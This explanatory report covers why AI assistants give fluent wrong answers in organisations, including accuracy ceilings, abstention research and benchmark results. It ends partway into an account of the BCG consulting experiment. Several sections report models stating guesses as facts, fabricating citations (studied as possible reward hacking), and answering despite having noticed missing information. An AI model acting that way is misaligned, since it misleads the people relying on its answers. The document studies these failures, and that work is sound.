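# Where AI judgment is reliable and where human verification is needed in organisations

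## What a high-confidence error is and how missing context produces one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. Many organisations now use these models as assistants to answer staff questions, draft letters and reports, and write software changes. Many of the answers are right, but the wrong ones tend to come in the same fluent, assured prose, which makes it hard to tell which answers a person needs to check.

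A *high-confidence error* is a wrong answer worded as firmly as a right one, with no sign that it is wrong. Researchers more often use the term "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood stated with confidence, which is much the same thing. But "hallucination" suggests that the answer was made up, and many office errors are instead answers that would be correct at another company.

Suppose an employee asks the firm's AI assistant how much notice the contract requires, and the assistant replies that it requires 30 days' notice in writing, when the contract actually requires 90. A careful reader couldn't spot the error from the reply alone, because 30 days is a common notice period and the wording is normal. The model made the error because it had never received the firm's contract. This is called *missing context*, which means information that would settle the answer but is in neither the model's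 training data nor what the user gave it.

The employee's wording made things worse because it didn't say which contract or which side was giving notice. That made it an *underspecified question*, one that lacks a detail needed to fix a single right answer. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions whose context lacks a required detail from questions whose aim is unclear, and this one arguably has both faults. The paper proposes that the model has answered a different question from the one the user asked. Here that would be "How much notice do contracts usually require?", to which 30 days is a decent answer. A detector based on this idea uses the model's written reasoning alone to reconstruct the question that the reasoning seems to address, and flags the answer if that question differs from the user's. In tests on nine datasets and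 four models, the detector beat the competing methods in 33 of 36 settings.

The assistant could instead have declined to answer, said that it didn't have the contract, or asked for a copy, all of which are forms of *abstention*. Or it could have written "I think it's probably 30 days", which is *hedging*, or wording that signals doubt. That reply would still have given the wrong number, but with a warning that it might be wrong.

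### Why a wrong answer reads like a right one

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply ends. Suppose a reply so far reads "The contract requires". Because of the contracts, HR guides and forum posts in the training data, "30" is the most likely continuation, well ahead of "60" and "90". Once the software picks "30", the model takes that choice into account in predicting the rest, and the reply continues with "days' notice in writing". The same words would have followed if the software had picked "90". The reader can't see whether the model gave "30" a probability of 60% or 99%.

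*A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a journal article for life scientists, attributes fluent errors to the way the model predicts a plausible continuation without looking up a verified fact at any step. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models learn grammar, spelling and politeness well because these follow patterns that recur throughout the training data. A one-off detail follows no such pattern, so well-written prose is almost no evidence that the details in it are correct.

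Current assistants do more than predict text. Developers also train them to follow instructions, many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, and some can search the web. These abilities help when the answer can be worked out or found, but not when it depends on a clause in a contract that the model has never received.

### The ceiling on accuracy

A small calculation shows how hard this limit is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of firms require 30 days' notice, 25% require 60 days and 15% require 90, and that nothing in the employee's question distinguishes this firm from the rest. Let the model answer "30" with probability $a$, "60" with probability $b$ and "90" with probability $c$, where $a+b+c=1$. Its chance of being right is

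$$0.60a + 0.25b + 0.15c.$$

This is a weighted average of three numbers, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, 0.60, and it reaches 0.60 only if the model answers "30" every time. A more capable model might learn the three percentages more precisely, but its accuracy still could not exceed 60%. A model that varied its answers in proportion to the frequencies would do worse, at 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225, or about 45%. In general, the best achievable accuracy for an input $x$ is $\max_y P(y \mid x)$, the probability of the most common answer among all cases that give the model the same input.

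A partial clue may raise the best achievable accuracy only slightly. Suppose half of all firms are large, and the question reveals the firm's size. If large firms split 35/45/20 across the three notice periods and small firms split 85/5/10 (which averages out to the same 60/25/15), the best guess is 60 days for a large firm and 30 for a small one. Those guesses are right 45% and 85% of the time, or 65% overall, compared with 60% without the clue. If 30 days were also the most common period among large firms, the clue would not improve accuracy.

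The 60% is also an average across firms, and no single firm gets that accuracy. The assistant is right every time at a firm with 30-day contracts and wrong every time at a firm with 90-day contracts, where asking again produces the same wrong answer. A software vendor that tested the assistant across many clients would still report 60% accuracy.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. In the notice example, such a model would give "30 days" with 60% confidence and still be wrong for 40% of firms. Calibration does not raise the ceiling on accuracy, but readers can see how high that ceiling is if they are shown the model's confidence.

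A model that can't beat the ceiling can still avoid errors by declining to answer some questions. Suppose 100 employees at 100 different firms each ask a question, and half of them attach their contract. A model that answers everyone has a *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, of 100%. It gets about 20 answers wrong, 40% of the 50 for which it has no contract, so its *selective risk*, the error rate among the questions it answers, is about 20%. A model that answers only the employees who attached a contract has a coverage of 50% and a selective risk close to zero, assuming it reads contracts correctly.

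The ceiling itself rises only if the model gets the missing fact. The employee can paste in the contract, or the assistant can ask for it. The firm can also set up *retrieval*, in which software searches a document store and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. Which of these works depends on where the fact is.

### Where the deciding fact lies

| Location of the deciding fact | In the notice example | What brings it within reach |
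|---|---|---|
| Public and stable | A legal minimum notice period, unchanged for decades | Usually the model's training alone |
| Public but recent | A change to that minimum last month | A web search or a newer model |
| In a document supplied | The notice clause of an attached contract | Correct reading of the attachment |
| In an internal system not supplied | A signed amendment in the HR database | Retrieval, or a person who pastes it in |
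| In people's heads | A manager's spoken promise to accept 60 days | A question to the manager |

Models do best on stable public facts, though they still make mistakes on rare ones. They can get recent facts wrong because their training data ends at a fixed date, called the knowledge cutoff. If a law changes after the cutoff, the model still has the old rule, reinforced by years of text that repeats it, and the outdated answer reads exactly as it did when it was true.

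If the user attaches the contract, that context is no longer missing. The model can still misread it or pick the wrong clause, but a reviewer can catch that by opening the same document. An error caused by an unseen amendment in a database is harder to catch. Suppose the attached contract specifies 30 days and the amendment changes it to 90. The assistant answers "30 days" and quotes the clause accurately, so anyone who compares the reply with the attachment will approve it. No search will find the manager's promise, because nobody wrote it down.

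A human reviewer who reads only the reply and does not know the firm's notice period has no better basis for judging "30 days" than the model had for producing it. Reviewers may also accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. The share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches is the *detection rate*. For example, if an assistant gives 40 wrong answers and the reviewer catches 30, the detection rate is 75%. Checking takes time, so an organisation has to decide which tasks get a full check, a sampled check or none. A *verification map* records these decisions and the evidence for them.

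### Why models guess when they could abstain

The ceiling explains why a guess must sometimes be wrong, but not why the model guesses when it could answer "I don't have your contract". The best-known explanation is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. One part of the explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and the other concerns the tests developers use to judge the finished model.

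Their standard example is a birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth, with the instruction to respond only if it was known. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. To show that errors of this kind follow from pretraining even when the training data contains no mistakes, Kalai and colleagues turn text generation into a yes/no test. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and label each one. Any language model can sit this test, since one can label as valid whatever the model gives a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

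$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because every person has 364 wrong dates. $\delta$ measures miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must generate false ones, at roughly twice its error rate on the test.

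Models make this kind of error more often on facts that rarely appear in their training data. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. The argument builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once.

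The theorem covers only models that have had no training beyond pretraining, and it assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, which isn't true of notice periods. Rarity also doesn't explain every error. Models have been notorious for fabricating book and article references, even though these usually appear in many places, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way neural networks store such details. However, they cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns, published in 2026, as largely confirming the link between errors and facts that appear only once in the training data. This suggests that models are even more likely to get an organisation's house rules wrong than an obscure birthday, because those rules don't appear in the training data at all.

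Further training could in principle teach the model to abstain in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it only partly does because of how models are tested. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Developers choose between models, data and training methods partly by these scores and so, on this argument, end up selecting for guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little.

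A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost $L$ points. A model with confidence $p$ in its answer can expect $p - (1-p)L$ from giving it. Now set the penalty at $L = t/(1-t)$ for some threshold $t$. Answering pays when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

and multiplying through by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. A penalty of 1 point thus makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With the notice question, where confidence can honestly be no higher than 60%, a guess is worth +0.2 points at a penalty of 1 and −0.6 at a penalty of 3. Whether the assistant should answer depends on what a wrong notice period would cost the firm, and the model has no way of working that out from the question.

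Accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers, as two OpenAI models from 2025 show. Kalai and colleagues compared them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got more right than GPT-5-mini (20.6% against 16.0%) but also far more wrong (76.8% against 20.8%), because GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions. The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric", and told both models that errors carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini almost entirely stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, but its errors rose to 76.7%. It gave nearly ten additional wrong answers for each additional right one, so its earlier abstentions had been well placed.

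They also tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered plain accuracy for all four models, which illustrates their point about incentives, since a developer who measures only accuracy would discard the safeguard. When the prompt stated how answers would be scored, the safeguard improved the scores. It works when a model's guesses vary, as they do for birthdays. It would fail on the notice question if a model gave the most common answer both times, because the two answers would match even when they were wrong.

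### How well the account holds up

The main weakness is in the causal evidence. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, observes that *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, names two contributors, inability (the model lacks the fact) and incentive (training rewards an answer over an abstention), but does not separate them by experiment. Vempala, one of the four authors, has called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk with the same title, although the *Nature* version added the tests described above.

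Naboulsi tried to distinguish the two explanations with 900 questions that asked for court cases or scientific papers. For some questions the right citation existed but was obscure; for others none existed. A model that is merely unable to recall the source should behave much the same on both. Across twelve versions of open-weight models, from raw pretrained ones to fully trained ones, fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. This appears to favour the incentive explanation, but the study had preregistered a prediction that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", since a model that has simply learned to follow instructions will also supply citations when asked. Settling the matter would take an experiment that changes the reward during training, which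 neither Naboulsi nor Kalai and colleagues ran.

In the open-rubric results, one line in the prompt can take GPT-5-mini from abstaining on 63% of questions to abstaining on under 2%, which suggests that abstention depends at least partly on learned behaviour and not only on ability. But the same experiments show that instructions have limits. Even when the prompt stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four frontier models guessed so often that their scores were negative, lower than if they had never answered.

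*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how people perceive the reliability of these systems, describes two rival explanations alongside this one. The first is based on a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, which would make some hallucination unavoidable. But a model can still avoid errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues note that one that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is useless. The second explanation is that training on human ratings causes hallucination, because raters prefer responses that agree with them. If an employee writes "it's 30 days, isn't it?", the model may agree even if that figure is wrong.

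### Signals of not knowing inside the model

Several studies suggest that models have an internal trace of what they do and do not know, without which better grading could achieve little. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate, interpretable components. They found components that respond to whether the model recognises a particular athlete or film. Adjusting these components could make the model refuse questions about people and films it did recognise, which shows that they affect its behaviour.

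*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The model has a "can't answer" pathway that is active by default. A familiar name switches it off, and the model goes on to answer. The paper suggests that hallucinations often arise when a name is familiar enough to switch off the pathway but the model lacks the particular fact. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the work for a general audience. Claude 3.5 Haiku is old and small by the standards of late 2026, so the exact circuit is mostly of historical interest.

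*Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, reports that another small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, internally represents whether a question has an answer, and that this representation is separate from the model's tendency to abstain. The relevant information can therefore be present inside the model without affecting its reply. This fits the view that training shapes abstention separately from knowledge, though it is one investigation of one model.

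It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the notice question, because Ferrando and colleagues asked about athletes and films, and a firm's contract terms are a different sort of unknown. But "notice period" is a very familiar phrase in business English. If familiarity makes a model less likely to decline to answer, the model may be less likely to decline a question about a firm's own rule, phrased in everyday words, than one about an obscure stranger's birthday.

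## What models do when the information they need is absent

An AI assistant that has never received a contract can ask for it or guess what it contains. Researchers have measured how often models do each when a question leaves out a detail, such as which contract the employee means, and when the question is complete but the model never learned the answer in training.

### Questions with the subject removed

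Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each that left out the person, place or thing it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The right answer stayed the same, so they could compare a model's performance with and without that detail. They registered their hypotheses in advance and tested both versions on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: two of Google's Gemma models and one each from OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia.

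The models answered 98.3% of the time when they had the full question. When the question lacked its subject, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time and answered the rest. The error rate among the questions they answered (selective risk) rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

The models gave slightly fewer wrong answers in total when the questions were shortened. Out of every 100 full questions, they got 59.9 right and 38.5 wrong. Out of every 100 shortened ones, they got 31.8 right and 34.5 wrong. Right answers roughly halved because the models asked for clarification instead. An organisation that counted only wrong answers would see no harm from vague questions, even though the answers its staff received were more likely to be wrong than right.

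Removing the subject from a question has a larger estimated effect when results are compared question by question than when they are averaged. In 469 cases, the same model answered both versions of a question. Without the subject, the answer went from right to wrong in 97 cases and from wrong to right in 20. The missing subject made no difference in the other 352, presumably because the model would have missed the question anyway or the shortened version still pointed to one answer. Sadi and colleagues estimate that removing the subject from a given question multiplies the odds of an error by about 4 (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 6.1). The pooled figures, which mix easy and hard questions, give a factor of only 1.7.

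| Model | Asked or declined | Selective risk, full question | Selective risk, subject removed | Wrong answers with no hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |
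| All five | 33.7% | 39.1% | 52.0% | 75.3% |

All five models asked about equally often, but the effect on their accuracy varied a lot. Gemma 3's error rate rose by 18 points and Nemotron's by less than 3. Nemotron may have been better at choosing which questions to ask about.

Errors were also more common in specialist subjects, at 57.4% of answers against 34.0% for general knowledge. The error rate was lowest on full general questions, at 28.9%, and highest on shortened specialist ones, at 67.2%. Part of this gap comes from the choice of questions, because just over half of the specialist set came from TruthfulQA, a test written to lead models to repeat common falsehoods.

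### Hedging as a warning sign

A wrong guess would do less damage if its wording warned the reader, so two raters classified each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or in between, which included plain statements. Wrong answers were typically plain statements, with 75.3% containing no hedge and only 2.1% rated assertive.

The models did hedge more when they were wrong, 24.7% of the time against 11.1% when they were right. A standard way to express how useful such a signal is is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the wrong one carries the stronger hedge, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means the signal separates right from wrong perfectly. If a hedge is simply present or absent, the figures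 above give

$$0.247 \times 0.889 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.247 \times 0.111 + 0.753 \times 0.889) \approx 0.57.$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the wrong answer is hedged. The bracket covers ties, which make up about 70% of pairs because most answers, right or wrong, are unhedged. Sadi and colleagues got 0.56 with all three levels of wording.

Hedging is a poor guide to which answers a reviewer should check. In this study, a reviewer who checked only the hedged answers would have read about 17% of all answers and caught about 25% of the errors, while checking a random 17% would have caught about 17%. Unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

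Hedges did not reliably identify the guesses either. When the subject was missing, 27.3% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% for the full questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model named the subject it had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions (5.7%). This is arguably the most harmful omission, because an employee who reads "Assuming you mean the supplier contract" can spot a wrong assumption without knowing the right answer.

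The study has clear limits. The researchers tested no proprietary models, and they turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting. They told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which does little to encourage clarifying questions. The questions were trivia and exam items in English, quite different from what an employee would ask. Fourteen referred to multiple-choice options that the researchers had not shown the models, so no model could have answered them properly. Without those fourteen, selective risk rises from 34.1% to 48.8%, so the main result still holds.

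The labels are a bigger worry, because both raters had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers. An AI-assisted audit after the scoring reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, 238 of them to shortened questions. The models abstained on 239 shortened questions in total, so the 33.7% figure depends almost entirely on this audit. Under the original labels, roughly two-thirds of the replies to shortened questions would have counted as errors. The correction looks right, because a request for clarification isn't a wrong answer, and the researchers published every label they changed. But the mistake had gone unnoticed even though the two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both scored. A firm that grades its own assistant could easily make the same mistake and penalise the behaviour it wants.

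### Models that notice the gap and answer anyway

The low reasoning settings matter because a model that writes out its reasoning is more likely to notice missing information. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, examined whether noticing is enough to make a model abstain. They call a question answerable if the information supplied supports exactly one valid answer. The notice-period question is not answerable by this definition, because 30, 60 and 90 days all fit what the employee wrote.

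In one study, open and closed models abstained only 18.6% to 41.4% of the time on questions that lacked necessary information, although the same models did well on complete questions. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, 18.6%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking abstained 21.1% of the time. Both are small models from 2025, so their results don't represent the state of the art in late 2026.

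Gu and colleagues then had a language model read the tested model's written reasoning and judge whether the tested model had recognised that information was missing. They used human annotators to validate those judgments. Quite often, the tested model recognised that information was missing but still gave a definite answer. Gu and colleagues call the difference between how often a model detects missing information and how often it abstains the *detection-to-abstention gap*.

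Ordinary training narrows the gap between detecting that information is missing and declining to answer, but doesn't close it. The researchers trained both models on questions with missing premises, using a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each question and rewards those that are better than the rest of the group. Abstention rose from 21.1% to 63.6% for the Qwen model and from 18.6% to 52.7% for the DeepSeek model. But the trained Qwen model detected the problem in 77.8% of cases and the trained DeepSeek model in 64.7%, so they detected it and answered anyway on about 14 and 12 questions in 100, respectively.

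These gaps account for less than half of the remaining failures. The trained Qwen model failed to detect the missing information in about 22% of questions, and the DeepSeek model in about 35%.

One possible cause is that developers train models to reason mostly on mathematics and programming problems with checkable solutions, which give them little practice at declining to answer. Gu and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, as evidence that intensive reasoning training can make models worse at this. That work predates today's leading models, but it is a reason not to assume that a model with stronger reasoning will also be better at recognising when it shouldn't answer.

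### Training a model to judge before it solves

Gu and colleagues propose a remedy called Judge-Then-Solve, which makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it tries to answer it. The model first writes a short block with an audit of its context, an integrity check and a conclusion of either "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it concludes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. With the notice question, it should record that it has no contract and stop before writing anything about typical notice periods.

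Training has two stages. The model first learns the format from worked examples. It then goes through reinforcement learning with a reward that has four parts. One part checks the format. Another checks that the reply matches the model's own conclusion, so that a model that writes "unanswerable" and then answers loses out. A small adjustment for length, of at most 0.1 points either way, applies only to failures. It favours shorter reasoning if information was missing and longer reasoning if it was not. The remaining part scores the outcome:

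| | Model abstains | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information missing | +1 | – | 0 |
| Information complete | −1 | +1 | 0 |

These values imply how sure a model should be before it abstains. Let $q$ be the probability that information is missing and $r$ the chance that the model would answer correctly if it were not. On the outcome score alone, an abstention is worth $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ on average and an answer is worth $(1-q)r$, so the model should abstain when

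$$q > \frac{1+r}{2+r}.$$

A model that always solves complete questions ($r = 1$) should therefore abstain only if it estimates a greater than two-thirds chance that something is missing. The penalty of −1 is meant to stop it from declining every question.

The scoring also has the side effect of encouraging a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer to a complete question, because a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns −1. Judge-Then-Solve teaches a model to recognise an incomplete question, but it doesn't encourage the model to abstain when it lacks a fact, such as somebody's birthday.

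Gu and colleagues report that models trained this way abstain nearly 100% of the time once they notice that information is missing, and that they write less on questions they can't answer. The tests included MedIQ, a set of medical diagnosis cases. Medicine is an obvious use, since patients often leave out symptoms, test results or the drugs they take. But the near-100% figure applies only to gaps that the model notices, and unnoticed gaps caused most of the failures after ordinary training. How much the new training helps therefore depends largely on whether the compulsory audit also makes models notice more gaps.

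### Facts missing from the model's memory

To find out whether models admit ignorance of a fact, researchers need hard questions that contain enough detail to identify the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, built at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous. For example, it added the name of the court and the year to a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Adding detail in this way is close to the reverse of what Sadi and colleagues did.

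The models get no search tool or documents. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

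Artificial Analysis has since replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Write $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, and $N$ for their total. The three published measures are then

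$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{N-c}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N}.$$

The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Unlike the other measures, the hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and non-answers.

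### Why a 69% hallucination rate can mean 24% wrong answers

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis' results page for the new question set. At maximum reasoning effort, it scores 68% on accuracy and 46 on the net measure, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. For every 100 questions, it therefore got 68 right and 22 wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 10.

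Its hallucination rate is therefore about 69%, which is its 22 errors divided by the 32 questions it failed to get right. If partial answers are ignored, its selective risk is about 24%, which is the same 22 errors divided by the 90 questions it answered.

Users will find that 24% of the model's answers are wrong, on questions that Artificial Analysis selected for being hard. The 69% hallucination rate does not mean that 69% of the answers are false, although that is a natural and serious misreading.

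The two measures can rank models differently. Among the first models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, hallucination rates were 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. But Haiku got only 16% of all the questions right, while GPT-5 got 39%. When they did answer, the two models were wrong about equally often, as the table shows. The table's columns for wrong answers, questions answered and selective risk are calculated from the published scores, as are Fable's hallucination rate and Carbon's accuracy. These calculations ignore partial answers.

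| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Answered | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1 | 16% | 22% | 38% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | v1 | 39% | 49% | 88% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | v1 | 39% | 39% | 78% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 90% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 63% | 11% | 7% |

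A hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to five of the ten questions it neither got right nor wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81% (22/27), while its selective risk would fall slightly, to 23% (22/95).

That doesn't make the measure useless. If $A$ is accuracy and $h$ the hallucination rate, selective risk is

$$\frac{h(1-A)}{A + h(1-A)},$$

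again ignoring partial answers. Hold $h$ at 69% and vary the difficulty of the questions. With 95% accuracy, selective risk is about 3.5%. With 10% accuracy it is about 86%. So the 24% applies to this particular set of questions, and a user with easier ones would see far fewer errors.

A firm's own rules are at the other extreme. The model has learned none of them, so its accuracy is close to zero apart from lucky guesses, and $h$ becomes roughly the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. If the published rates carried over, Fable 5.1 would give a wrong answer to about 69 of every 100 such questions and Gemini 4 Carbon to about 11. That assumption is doubtful, because the test covers public facts, and a common notice period is much easier to guess than the heating value of coke. Still, for a firm that expects to ask about things the model can't know, the hallucination rate is probably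 the more informative of the two.

### Models that now abstain more often

Google's models have become much better at declining to answer when they don't know. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after the test's launch, with a net score of 13 and an accuracy of 53%, compared with 39% for Grok 4. Those figures imply that it answered about 40% of questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate well above 80%. On the new question set, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%, the lowest of any model. Command A+ has the third lowest, at 14%. The change of question set makes the comparison between generations inexact, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

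The drawback is that Carbon answered fewer questions. Its net score of 54, the highest in the ranking, and its hallucination rate together imply that it got about 59 questions in 100 right and fewer than 5 wrong. It answered about 63, while Fable 5.1 answered 90. Compared with Fable 5.1, Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions and about 17 fewer wrong ones.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses $L$, Fable 5.1 scores $68 - 22L$ points per 100 questions and Carbon about $58.6 - 4.6L$. The two are equal when $L$ is about 0.54, so Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, as perhaps in a brainstorm. When $L$ is 3, Carbon scores about 45 points and Fable 2. Abstentions score zero here, but somebody then has to look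 up the answer, and counting that work would favour Fable somewhat.

Argon seems to have given up more to reach its 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, so it can be no higher than 46, and with so few errors its accuracy must be below 50%. It therefore left about half the questions or more without a full answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 at launch and ranked fourth out of 36. On the results page for the original set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model of that size can't answer many of the questions correctly, so it must have withheld a full answer to most of them.

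Some leading models have not moved as far. On the same page, as of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with a score of 44, and Fable 5.1 has 43. Fable's accuracy is 67%, which implies about 24 wrong answers in 100. Astra's accuracy is at most 65%, so it gave no more than 21. Astra scored slightly higher because it made fewer errors, though still far more than Carbon later made on the new set.

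General ability has been a poor guide to how models behave when they lack information. In the 2025 results, the older Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, both of which did better on general tests. Scores also varied by subject, and models from three laboratories led across the six domains. A firm that chose an assistant for its overall ranking could therefore end up with one that guesses more in the subject that matters to the firm.

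Developers now have more reason to care about the test because Artificial Analysis includes it in its overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and another 5% depends on how often the model avoided a wrong answer on questions it did not get right. This partly answers the complaint that the usual tests reward guessing. There is little sign that developers have trained their models on the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private parts of version 1.1 were almost identical, with a mean difference of 0.2 points.

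These results also call for caution because every model in the test was told that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, and an office assistant may not have been told this. GPT-5-mini's abstentions depended on one line in the prompt. Carbon and Argon may be more robust, but a firm that picks either for its caution should check that it still abstains under the firm's own system prompt.

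## Consultants who used GPT-4 on a case it got wrong

In the tests described so far, researchers graded a model's answers directly. In an organisation, an employee usually reads the answer first and can reject it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best-known experiments on how often people do so at work. In 2023, the researchers worked with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, to give some of its consultants a business case that the consultants could solve but that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, tended to get wrong. About 85% of those who worked without AI found the right answer, compared with 65% of those who had GPT-4.

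### Two sets of tasks, three conditions

The experiment involved 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Most were early in their careers. The researchers randomly assigned 385 of them to a series of product-development tasks and the other 373 to the business case. Everyone first completed a similar task without AI as a baseline.

Within each group, the researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own report on the experiment, describes the overview as about 30 minutes of instruction, examples and practice. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because BCG counted their participation towards performance reviews and bonuses and named the top 20% to their managers.

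### A spreadsheet that looked complete

The business case was about Kleding, a fictional clothing company with three brands, one each for men, women and children. The consultants had to tell the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue, and why. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results.

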